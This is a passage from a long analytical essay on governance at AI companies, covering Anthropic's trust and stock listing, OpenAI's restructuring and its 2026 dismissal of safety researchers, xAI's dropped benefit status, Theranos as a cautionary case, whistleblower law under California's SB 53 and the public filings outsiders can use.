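Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's four members in October were a global health leader, a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government on security. The board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, a former White House official. All of them are accomplished, but none is known mainly for work in AI safety. OpenAI's equivalent committee has two AI safety specialists.

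### What the listing made stronger

The listing helped outsiders in one respect, by reducing the stake they need to sue Anthropic's directors. The directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue if the directors neglect that duty. At a private company they need at least 2% of the stock, which at Anthropic's size would be worth nearly $30 billion. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so a modest charity could now bring such a case.

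A lawsuit against the directors would probably fail. The law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. A board that spent an afternoon considering a danger and then released the model would usually be protected. But a lawsuit can make documents public even if the directors win.

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the trust, where the trustees could publicly object to how the company had handled a model. A single critical commentary would be informative, but a run of commentaries with no criticism would be weak evidence that the trustees had been captured, since the company might be behaving well.

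The trust's own rules have been much harder to examine. Four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, called the trust opaque and reported that its terms were undisclosed. loops also pointed to an unpublished voting agreement that might bind the trust to choose directors in certain ways. Outsiders could see from the charter that the company had to warn the trust before some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

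### When the founders leave

Once the founders' special share is gone, Anthropic's board will split into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Companies used to adopt staggered terms to defend against hostile takeovers, because a buyer needs two elections to win a majority of the board. Most large US companies have since given them up. Under Delaware law, shareholders can generally remove directors with staggered terms only for misconduct or a similar cause, unless the charter provides otherwise.

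Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. The staggered board would help it resist an impatient investor, but might also slow down trustees who wanted to replace a director they regretted choosing. The charter also provides for the transfer of the trust's share. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions after a transfer. Without a body like the trust to support them, those provisions would depend on shareholders with an interest in enforcing them.

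Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to oversee such consequential decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders helped pick the first trustees, which might preserve the mission or compromise the trust's independence. The trustees serve one-year terms, which offer much less protection than the 14-year term of a Federal Reserve governor. But the other trustees decide whether to renew each term, and can do so indefinitely, so management can't simply wait for a critic's term to run out and then choose a successor.

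### OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI's change was larger than Anthropic's and drew far more scrutiny from public officials. Before the change, a nonprofit controlled a company that capped investors' profits. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The company's operating agreement put its duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

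In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that such proposals would leave the nonprofit mainly handing out charitable grants. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The restructuring that October gave investors ordinary shares with no cap on their profits, but left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the company's board.

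The Foundation has a stronger formal position than Anthropic's trust. It appoints every member of OpenAI's board and doesn't need the agreement of any company committee. Its power over the board also doesn't depend on its 26% of the equity, so OpenAI could sell more stock without weakening that power.

In the dispute over the power-grid model, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could halt the release directly. If the company's directors resisted, the Foundation could replace them that same week. But to reach a majority, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano would need the votes of four colleagues, all of whom also serve on the company's board. The Foundation has more legal power than Anthropic's trust but is less separate from the people it oversees.

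The duties of OpenAI's directors also changed. In most matters they may now balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. At the attorneys general's insistence, however, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. Anthropic's stated purpose contains no comparable rule, and requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its public benefit.

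The exception is valuable, but someone has to decide which questions it covers. Whether to release a model that can help make a toxin is plainly a safety question, and whether to hire 500 salespeople is not, but many important decisions lie in between, such as how much computing power to give safety researchers or whether to promise a large customer a new model by June. If directors treat the June promise as a commercial matter, they may weigh the revenue they would lose by refusing it, and the safety rule applies only once the deadline is close.

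Under the old agreement the mission came first in all of these decisions, so the restructuring narrowed the mission's priority on paper. But the earlier rule had done little to stop the company's growing dependence on investors, and it gave no outside official a detailed list of conditions to monitor. The attorneys general can take a charity to court if its directors misuse it, and they now also have written terms to hold OpenAI to. Anthropic has no such agreement with a public authority.

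### The missing word "safely"

Many critics noticed a smaller change, to the mission statement in OpenAI's tax returns. In its return for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024, which it filed after the restructuring, the mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", without "safely" or the phrase about financial return.

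The deletion is weak evidence, though it looks worse alongside the closed safety teams and hurried tests of the same period. OpenAI had used the shorter wording in its published charter, a statement of principles, since 2018. A mission statement on a tax form gives nobody a vote and does not bind the directors of OpenAI Group. The safety conditions that do bind them became more specific at almost the same time. OpenAI had also just given investors shares with uncapped returns, so it could hardly keep describing itself as free from the need to make money.

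The wording of OpenAI's mission would matter more if the company relied on it. A director who wanted to approve a risky release might argue that the mission is to spread the benefits of AI, and that delay keeps them from people who are ill or poor. The word "safely" would have made that argument a little harder. For now, the shift from putting the mission first to balancing it against profit is the more important change in wording, though it attracted less attention because it takes longer to explain.

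### The first year under the agreement

OpenAI has met the conditions on directors who serve only the nonprofit, which are the easiest to check. These conditions specify a particular post or a number, so someone would have noticed if OpenAI had missed them.

Conditions that depend on judgement are harder to assess. The company's board decides which of its own directors count as independent, and if the Foundation asks for little staff or access, it can receive little without anyone breaching the agreement. The two delays that Kolter's committee requested are the best sign that someone is using the new powers, but the Foundation appears to lack staff dedicated to oversight, which is the best reason to doubt that anyone is using them fully.

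The OpenAI Foundation must notify California's attorney general before certain changes, which gives the attorney general a chance to object in time. Neither Enron's shareholders nor Boeing's ever had that chance. But the public may not see the notice, so a year without a public dispute could mean that OpenAI has proposed no worrying changes, or that officials have dealt with them in private.

A stock market listing would be a harder test of the agreement than its first year was. OpenAI's lawyers would have to write a new charter, as Anthropic's did, and bankers might ask for changes that make the shares easier to sell. If the new charter required the consent of the company's own committee before the Foundation could remove a director, it would restrict the Foundation as Anthropic's charter restricted the trust. The attorneys general would have strong grounds to resist such a clause, because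 the Foundation's control is one of the conditions.

### How xAI lost its public purpose

Elon Musk's company xAI registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. By May 2024 it had given up the status without announcing it, and reporters found the change in state records more than a year later. At the time of the change, Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its mission.

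In March 2025 xAI merged with X, Musk's social media company, and in February 2026 the rocket company SpaceX absorbed the combined business. xAI's directors had once had a legal duty to consider the public interest. After the SpaceX deal, xAI had no separate shareholders who could have enforced such a duty.

These changes probably had less effect on who made the decisions. Musk led xAI throughout, and a duty to consider the public interest restrains a founder very little if no trust, foundation or independent shareholder can insist on it. The mergers also had plausible business reasons, since SpaceX could raise more money for data centres than xAI could alone. In some respects outsiders now have more information, because SpaceX now files public reports and xAI never did.

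The way xAI dropped its public purpose is more troubling than the loss of the legal commitment itself, because xAI let people believe for more than a year that the commitment still held. If xAI had concluded that benefit status was an empty formality, it could have said so and explained what would replace it. By contrast, Anthropic published its new voting rules before investors bought shares, and OpenAI negotiated with two attorneys general while facing organised opposition.

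## Secrecy and the treatment of employees who object

xAI kept quiet about dropping its public purpose. Theranos hid something more basic, which was that its blood analyser could do only a small part of what the company claimed. Several employees found out, but Theranos kept its staff apart and threatened those who spoke up, so for years their knowledge did little to protect patients.

### What Theranos claimed and what its analyser could do

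Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19, after dropping out of Stanford. She wanted to replace the needle and tubes of an ordinary blood test with a few drops from a fingertip, analysed in a machine the size of a desktop computer. In September 2013 Theranos began selling tests in Walgreens pharmacies. A year later investors valued the company at about $9 billion.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Theranos and Holmes for fraud in March 2018. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2018), Theranos offered patients more than 200 tests but never ran more than 12 of them on its own analyser, an older model. It ran another 50 to 60 on other companies' machines, which its engineers had altered to accept tiny samples. It ran the rest on standard laboratory equipment or sent the blood to outside laboratories. The miniLab, the newer machine that Holmes described to investors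 and journalists, never tested a patient's blood in the company's clinical laboratory.

Theranos took steps to hide this. In the summer of 2013, Walgreens executives gave blood in a room full of Theranos machines, and staff then ran some of the tests on altered machines from other manufacturers. Holmes also led the executives past rows of miniLabs that she had ordered staff to place in the clinical laboratory. Theranos told investors to expect more than $100 million of revenue in 2014, but it took in little more than $100,000. It raised over $700 million between late 2013 and 2015.

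Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations. She paid $500,000 and gave up her voting control, according to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018). In January 2022, after a criminal trial that covered much of the same evidence, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of the charges about patients. That July, another jury convicted Ramesh Balwani, the company's former president, on every count. Both received prison sentences of more than eleven years.

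### How Theranos kept its staff apart

In its early years, Theranos had engineers building the machine and chemists developing the tests. When a result came out wrong, either group's work could be at fault, and comparing data was the quickest way to find out. John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company, writes in *Bad Blood* (2018) that Holmes discouraged the groups from talking to each other and carried information between them herself. Each group could therefore blame the other, and only Holmes knew what was happening in both.

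Theranos later separated its research staff from the clinical laboratory and kept its own analysers in a restricted room that staff called Normandy. Carreyrou writes that when a state inspector visited in December 2013, employees showed her the room with the commercial machines but not Normandy. Employees signed strict confidentiality agreements, and in 2007 the company had sued several former employees for allegedly taking trade secrets.

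### What happened to the people who objected

Adam Rosendorff, a doctor, directed Theranos's clinical laboratory. He testified that shortly before the Walgreens launch he asked Holmes for more time because the tests were not ready. The launch went ahead, and he continued to question results until he left in November 2014. US law requires such a laboratory to have a qualified director, so Theranos filled the post with Balwani's dermatologist, Sunil Dhawan, who testified that he worked five to ten hours in the job over more than half a year.

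Erika Cheung joined the Theranos laboratory as a new graduate in October 2013. Her work included quality control, which means testing a sample whose contents are already known. If the machine gets the answer wrong, the laboratory should not use it on patients until it is fixed. Cheung testified that the machines failed often, and that colleagues discarded the readings furthest from the rest so that a machine could pass. According to company figures shown at the trial, the failure rate for one month in early 2014 was about one in four.

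Her colleague Tyler Shultz noticed a different problem, with the samples regulators send to check laboratories. Laboratories are supposed to test these in the same way as patients' blood, but Theranos reported results from commercial machines even for tests it ran on its own analyser for patients. Shultz described the practice to New York's health department under a false name, and an official replied that it would amount to cheating. In April 2014 he emailed Holmes. She passed the message to Balwani, who sent back an insulting reply, and Shultz resigned.

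Shultz had better access to the board than almost any employee has, because his grandfather, former US secretary of state George Shultz, was a director. He and Cheung both told his grandfather what they had seen, but the elder Shultz believed Holmes.

In 2015, when Theranos learned that Carreyrou was asking questions, its lawyers confronted Tyler Shultz at his grandfather's house and pressed him to sign a statement. He refused, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. Cheung received a letter threatening to sue her, delivered to an address very few people knew. That September she wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories. Its inspectors arrived the same month, and in January 2016 the agency said the laboratory's failings put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos later voided or corrected tens of thousands of results. At her trial, Holmes said she wished the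 company had listened to Cheung.

### A board of statesmen

By 2014 the directors included two former secretaries of state, Shultz and Henry Kissinger, a former defence secretary, two former senators, a retired admiral and a retired Marine general, James Mattis. One of the senators, Bill Frist, had been a transplant surgeon, and another director, William Foege, was an epidemiologist who had led the Centers for Disease Control, but neither specialised in laboratory testing. Theranos hoped to sell to the military, which was a plausible business reason to recruit such people. But a director who has never worked in a laboratory is unlikely to ask which machine produced a result. Mattis testified that he had not known the company used other manufacturers' machines, and that knowing it would have made him less enthusiastic.

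According to Carreyrou, two executives told a director in 2008 that Holmes's revenue forecasts were exaggerated, and the board at the time decided to replace her as chief executive. She talked the directors out of it in a meeting that lasted about two hours, then fired both executives.

In early 2014 Holmes made a repeat much less likely by persuading the board and shareholders to create a class of shares with 100 votes each, reserved for her. She expected to sell a lot of new stock, which would reduce her share of the company. The SEC alleged that shareholders had only a few days to consider the change. Afterwards she held just over half of the shares but more than 99% of the votes, because 51 of every 100 shares would give her 5,100 votes and leave everyone else with 49.

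Holmes owned just over half of the shares, so she did not need the extra votes to win an election that year. They protected her control in case she later held a smaller stake. Even if new investors had reduced her to 5% of the shares, she would have kept 84% of the votes. When Shultz sent his email that April, the directors were the only people at Theranos with the power to overrule Holmes. They could legally dismiss her as chief executive, but she could then dismiss them.

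### What outsiders could see before October 2015

Carreyrou's first article appeared in mid-October 2015. Much of what now seems damning came out only then or afterwards, but outsiders already had some evidence:

| Subject | Visible before October 2015 | Emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Almost no peer-reviewed data | Failed quality checks and discarded readings |
| Technology | Regulators had cleared one test, for herpes, in July 2015 | Theranos ran about 12 tests on its own analyser |
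| Board | Few directors with medical training | How little the directors knew |
| Staff | Frequent departures and lawsuits against former employees | Why people left, and the threats to Cheung and Shultz |
| Control | A charter amendment on file in Delaware | Holmes's share of the votes |

The lack of published data was the most useful of these signs. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his work on unreliable research, wrote about it in a leading medical journal in February 2015, though he did not accuse Theranos of fraud. By then Theranos had been selling tests to patients for more than a year. Young companies often keep their methods secret until they have patents, but Theranos could have published an independent laboratory's comparison of its results with those of standard machines without explaining how its analyser worked.

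The other signs were weaker. Startups often lose staff, companies do sue people who take trade secrets, and many founders have extra votes. The herpes clearance was real, but it also reassured people about tests it did not cover. An investor who put the visible signs together in the summer of 2015 would have had good reason to demand a comparison study, but not to conclude that the machine didn't work.

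### How secrecy and punishment reinforce each other

Suppose ten technicians each use a different analyser, and each sees it fail one check in four. If they can talk to each other, they will realise within a week that the design is at fault. If they can't, each may conclude that they have a bad machine or are making mistakes, and each reports a minor fault to the same manager. The manager then decides whether the board hears that the product is defective.

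Suppose one of ten technicians works out what is happening and complains, and the company fires her and threatens to sue. The other nine see what happened to her and stop complaining, without the company having to threaten them. The directors may take the silence as a sign that the problem has gone away. One case of retaliation can therefore damage oversight more than the loss of one employee would suggest, and it is hard to detect because the people it silences leave no record.

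Even without retaliation, colleagues may draw the same lesson if a company dismisses someone for a good reason but never explains it. The company then loses information it would have wanted.

### Legitimate secrets

Some secrecy protects the public or the business. An AI company has good reason to hide the details of how it trains its models, the passwords and network plans that would help a thief steal one, and any test result that amounts to instructions for making a toxin. Very few people should know about a security flaw before it is fixed.

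Holmes testified in her own defence that Theranos hid its altered machines from Walgreens and investors because the alterations were a trade secret that larger companies could copy. That could justify hiding how the engineers had altered the machines. It does not explain why Theranos hid from Walgreens, its business partner, that it was using them at all, or why a state inspector did not see the analysers.

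Secrecy endangers governance when it keeps information from the people whose job is to check the company. A company can keep a formula from competitors and still show it to a regulator, a director or an outside expert who has promised confidentiality. US trade secret law makes the same distinction. Since 2016, employees have been immune from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime.

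### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from revealing the promise. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing profit shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused, and said he expected to lose a stake worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed these terms in the same week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Longterm Wiki's *Reporting on OpenAI Superalignment team departures, May-July 2024* lists the restrictive agreements among the concerns her reporting raised about OpenAI's commitment to safety. Sam Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity, that he was embarrassed, and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI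 the power to take equity back. The signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, since chief executives sign many long documents. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

OpenAI may never have enforced the threat, but people who believed it would have kept quiet anyway. An observer in 2023 who saw few former employees criticising OpenAI and took this as a good sign would have been misled. Some of the criticism in the summer of 2024 may reflect a new freedom to speak rather than a sudden decline in safety.

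Like OpenAI, Anthropic had such terms. In July 2024 one of its co-founders acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to disparage the company. He said that former employees were free to disclose these clauses and that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy later made a similar commitment. Meta, by contrast, has enforced its terms. In March 2025 it persuaded an arbitrator to stop a former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting a critical memoir, based on her severance agreement. Meta called the book false, but the arbitrator did not rule on whether it was. The book is about Facebook, not AI models, but the case may also discourage Meta's AI researchers from criticizing the company.

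Such agreements are common across American business, usually in return for severance pay. OpenAI's were unusual because the company threatened to take away something employees already owned, and because the agreements were secret.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had brought in to examine it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

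OpenAI's public account of the dismissals is short. It said it dismissed the researchers "after a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In the same statement, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It also described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations but gave no specifics, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

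Other details come from the press and from Congress. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety research group Redwood Research. Bloomberg reported that some of the information in question was about the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs and notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. That arrest gave OpenAI a reason to enforce its secrecy rules more strictly.

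In their 8 October letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies, Korbak and two colleagues deny being the source for a September article in The Information. The article reported that OpenAI's new Astra model might be harder to monitor. The three argue that the leak damaged their work, because they had been trying to get several companies to agree on limits for models that people cannot monitor.

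Each of them also has a separate explanation:

| Researcher | What OpenAI apparently objected to | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | This was his job, and the company was still writing its policies as the investigation went on |
| Balesni | Probably his contacts with people at other organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
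| Wang | Opening a sensitive email in an executive's account | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes |

Korbak did not speak directly to *Fortune*, but he wrote on social media that OpenAI gave him the reason orally, not in writing. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

The three researchers do not deny sharing material with outsiders, but they say that none of it was confidential and that they stayed within the norms of the time. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Both could be right if the written rule was strict and everyone had been ignoring it. Safety researchers had often discussed their work with outside experts, and the three wrote that the company had encouraged this. A strict rule that is widely ignored lets managers choose whom to punish, because most of the team has probably broken it.

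The disappearing messages also don't show whether the researchers leaked secrets, since a leaker would use them but so would someone who always keeps them on for privacy. Their deletion also removed the record that could have cleared the researchers.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it did not. METR has had assessors inside the company since November, which counts against the theory that OpenAI wanted to end outside scrutiny. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July petition to slow AI development, so OpenAI would have had many other employees to punish if it punished dissent in general.

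On 29 October twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Citing the *New York Times*, they said that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. According to Constantin, OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter from the group's leader, Greg Casar. This suggests that warnings reached executives but went no further, though it doesn't show that anyone was punished for raising them.

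The Democrats asked for answers by 13 November on what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. These are still the most important facts missing from the public record. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the material was dangerous in the wrong hands or merely embarrassing, whether other employees had done the same and kept their jobs, or who first decided to investigate. The researchers also mention a rumour about a memo to the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

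### Earlier dismissals over confidential information

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers for alleged leaks before, as The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported in April 2024. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said the alleged leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He had also annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

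Google gave a similar reason in February 2021 when it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who led its AI ethics team. Google said that she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her email for evidence about Google's treatment of her colleague Timnit Gebru, who had left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models.

According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false". Companies can also withhold unwelcome findings without dismissing anyone. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* repeats a report that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on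 the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two employees had left over it.

These cases would look like a pattern even if every dismissal had been fair. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they have more chances to break a confidentiality rule. They also raise concerns as part of their job, so almost any safety researcher who loses a job will have objected to something beforehand.

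### Reporting channels and California's SB 53

After the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI published a policy in October 2024 on how employees can raise concerns, including through an anonymous hotline. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in mid-2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. The others included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that staff could report breaches anonymously, and that reports about the officer in charge of the policy could go to the board. xAI notes in its framework that employees may take concerns about imminent threats to the government.

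The company with the most open policy had the most public dispute about retaliation a year later. Employees can cite a published policy and outsiders can check it, but it doesn't reliably predict how managers will treat a particular person, and Enron also had a good ethics code. Public disputes are an uneven guide too, since a similar dismissal at Meta might go unnoticed.

Since January 2026, California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has protected employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage,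 from a single incident.

Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done in response, and tell directors and officers about the reports every quarter. Telling directors and officers could matter a good deal, because warnings at Boeing and Theranos depended on the goodwill of each manager on the way up.

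The law also helps an employee who sues. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must meet a demanding standard: clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason.

However, SB 53 does not cover conversations with outside safety groups. Soon after OpenAI's dismissals, Charlie Bullock of the legal research institute LawAI said he knew of no California law that protects disclosures to private third parties, and thought there probably shouldn't be one (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). His view is reasonable, since a company could hardly keep any secret if staff could pass it to whichever group they trusted. But without such protection, an employee who thinks a danger is serious, but has nothing that amounts to a breach of the law or a specific catastrophic threat, takes a risk if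 she consults the outside expert who may be best able to tell her whether she is right.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni would therefore have a stronger case if they had also raised a covered danger inside the company and could link their dismissals to having done so. Balesni's contacts with directors and senior executives might qualify, depending on what he told them. The law would not help any of them if they were dismissed only for what they sent to METR or Greenblatt.

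### Telling a justified dismissal from retaliation

A researcher can raise a valid concern and also break a serious rule, so proving that someone objected is not enough. Nor is it enough for the company to prove a breach, if it ignores the same breach by everyone else. Several observations would help more:

| Observation | Suggests a justified dismissal | Suggests retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Written and clear before the conduct | New, unwritten or widely ignored |
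| Other employees | People who had not objected lost their jobs for the same breach | They kept their jobs |
| Start of the investigation | After a specific leak | Soon after an objection |
| The reason | In writing, with a chance to reply | Oral, vague or changing |
| The decision-maker | Somebody the objection did not concern | An executive whom it criticised |
| The objection | The company continues to look into it | The company drops it |

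How a company treats other employees who commit similar breaches is the best evidence of whether it punished someone for the breach or for objecting, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to see. OpenAI's explanation would be much more convincing if it dismissed a salesperson in the same month for sending similar material to a customer.

The limited public evidence about OpenAI is mixed. The investigation seems to have followed a leak, and the work with outside assessors has continued. But Korbak says he got no written reason, and the researchers say they had no chance to answer at least one of the allegations. OpenAI may be keeping quiet because it expects a lawsuit, wants to protect the privacy of former staff, or can't describe the information without revealing it. Even then, it could still tell its remaining researchers exactly what they may discuss with outsiders, which is what the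 three asked for in their letter.

The Safety and Security Committee could still ask someone independent to read the investigation file, interview both sides and publish a conclusion that leaves out the secrets. A finding that the three employees had exposed details useful to a thief would do a lot to reassure their former colleagues. If the reviewer found that half the safety team had sent similar messages and only these three had lost their jobs, the committee would have to ask who chose them for dismissal.

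## What outsiders can observe at AI companies

Outsiders learned about OpenAI's three dismissals from a newspaper, the researchers' letter and members of Congress, because no law required the company to announce them. A publicly traded company would not have had to announce them either, because securities law requires companies to report what matters to investors, and the departure of three researchers rarely does.

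Most records that show how an AI company governs itself exist for other purposes, such as protecting investors or supervising charities. Different records cover different companies, and some appear two years after the events they describe.

### Filings by listed companies

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and its shares began trading on 19 November (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Investors had 24 days to study the company's new voting rules before trading began.

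A prospectus is usually the fullest account a company gives of who controls it, and it includes important contracts as exhibits. But a company writes one only when it wants to sell shares, and the information soon goes out of date. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft to regulators and has since postponed its offering. If it goes ahead, it doesn't have to publish the document until 15 days before it starts presenting to investors.

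Every year a listed company also sends shareholders a proxy statement before they vote on directors. It gives the directors' backgrounds, the names of any who missed more than a quarter of their meetings, and the formulas behind top executives' bonuses. It also lists deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. If OpenAI had been listed, its 2024 agreement with Helion would probably have appeared in the following spring's statement, a year before the trial. The company must report how often its audit, pay and nominating committees met, but not how often a safety committee did. Anthropic will have to publish this information for the first time in spring 2027 if its financial year ends in December.

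Some events can't wait for the annual statement. A listed company must report them on Form 8-K, usually within four business days:

| Event | What the company must disclose | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A director resigns over a disagreement that executives know about | The circumstances, and any letter the director wrote about them | Arguments that did not cause the resignation |
| A director or top officer leaves for another reason | The fact and the date | The reason, and the departure of a head of safety who is not a top officer |
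| The company changes its charter or bylaws | The new text | A board resolution that narrows a committee's powers |
| The company waives its ethics code for the chief executive or a top finance officer | Who received the waiver, when and for what | An exception to a safety framework |

The rule on disagreements gives a departing director unusual power to make a dispute public. If she resigns from Anthropic's board on a Monday because her colleagues overruled her on a release, the company must describe the dispute by Friday, and she can file a reply if she thinks the description is wrong. But if she cites other commitments, investors learn only the date she left.

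Enron's board approved Andrew Fastow's first partnership on 28 June 1999. Under the rule on waivers, investors would have known about the exception by 2 July. A company that wanted to avoid the filing could still argue, as the Enron director Herbert Winokur did, that its board had applied the code and not waived it.

Controlled companies such as Anthropic and SpaceX must make all these filings too, and anyone can read them free of charge.

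### Charters, tax returns and shareholders' requests

Private companies file much less than public ones. Anyone can order a copy of a company's charter from the state for a small fee, but the state does not alert the public to amendments. Outsiders have to keep checking for changes, which is why xAI's loss of its status as a benefit corporation went unnoticed for more than a year.

A charter can also refer to agreements that outsiders can't read. In October 2026 loops found that Anthropic's charter relied on the unpublished voting agreement even for its definition of "Founders". An earlier version had required either 61% of the directors or the investors' director to approve certain decisions, which were set out in another private agreement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no duty to publish its own agreement. loops expected that the stock market listing might make some of these documents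 public.

Because a nonprofit controls OpenAI, outsiders can consult a source that its rivals lack, the public tax return that US charities file each year. This return, Form 990, lists the charity's directors, its total number of employees, the pay of senior staff, deals with insiders, and significant changes to its governing documents. The number of employees would help to test the complaint that the OpenAI Foundation has nobody dedicated to overseeing the company.

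With the usual extension, a charity has until mid-November to file its return for the previous calendar year. The OpenAI Foundation's return for 2026, the first full year under OpenAI's new structure, may therefore not appear until November 2027. If a director left the Foundation in January 2026, the return might not show the departure until 22 months later, and it would not give the reason.

Shareholders can see more than the public. Under Delaware law they may inspect certain company records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating specific signs of wrongdoing. Boeing's shareholders used this right to obtain the agendas and board papers they relied on in their lawsuit. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the right mainly to formal records, such as minutes and the papers directors received, so shareholders will now seldom get emails. The company can also require shareholders to keep the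 records confidential, in which case the public may see nothing unless a shareholder sues.

At OpenAI, only investors and employee shareholders could make such a request, and startups often ask employees to give up the right. At Anthropic, anyone who buys a single share now has that right in principle, though courts generally expect the buyer to have owned the share when the suspected wrongdoing happened. In 2024 SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas, where a shareholder must normally have held shares for six months or own 5% of the company to make such a request.

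### Disclosure under AI laws

California's SB 53 is the most useful AI law for outsiders because it makes some documents public. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, which includes all five companies. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers their internal governance, and publish a report with each new model. They may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security if released, but must explain in general terms what they removed and why.

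Under SB 53, the company must publish any material change to its framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. A model can be released before that deadline. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. A company that did the same under SB 53 could wait until 13 June to explain the change, three weeks after releasing the model.

Officials receive more than the public does:

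| Law | What the public sees | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, reasons for changing them, and a report with each new model | Incident reports within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety frameworks, and a yearly report from a new state office | Incident reports within 72 hours |
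| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to limit a risk | The full frameworks and model reports, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days |

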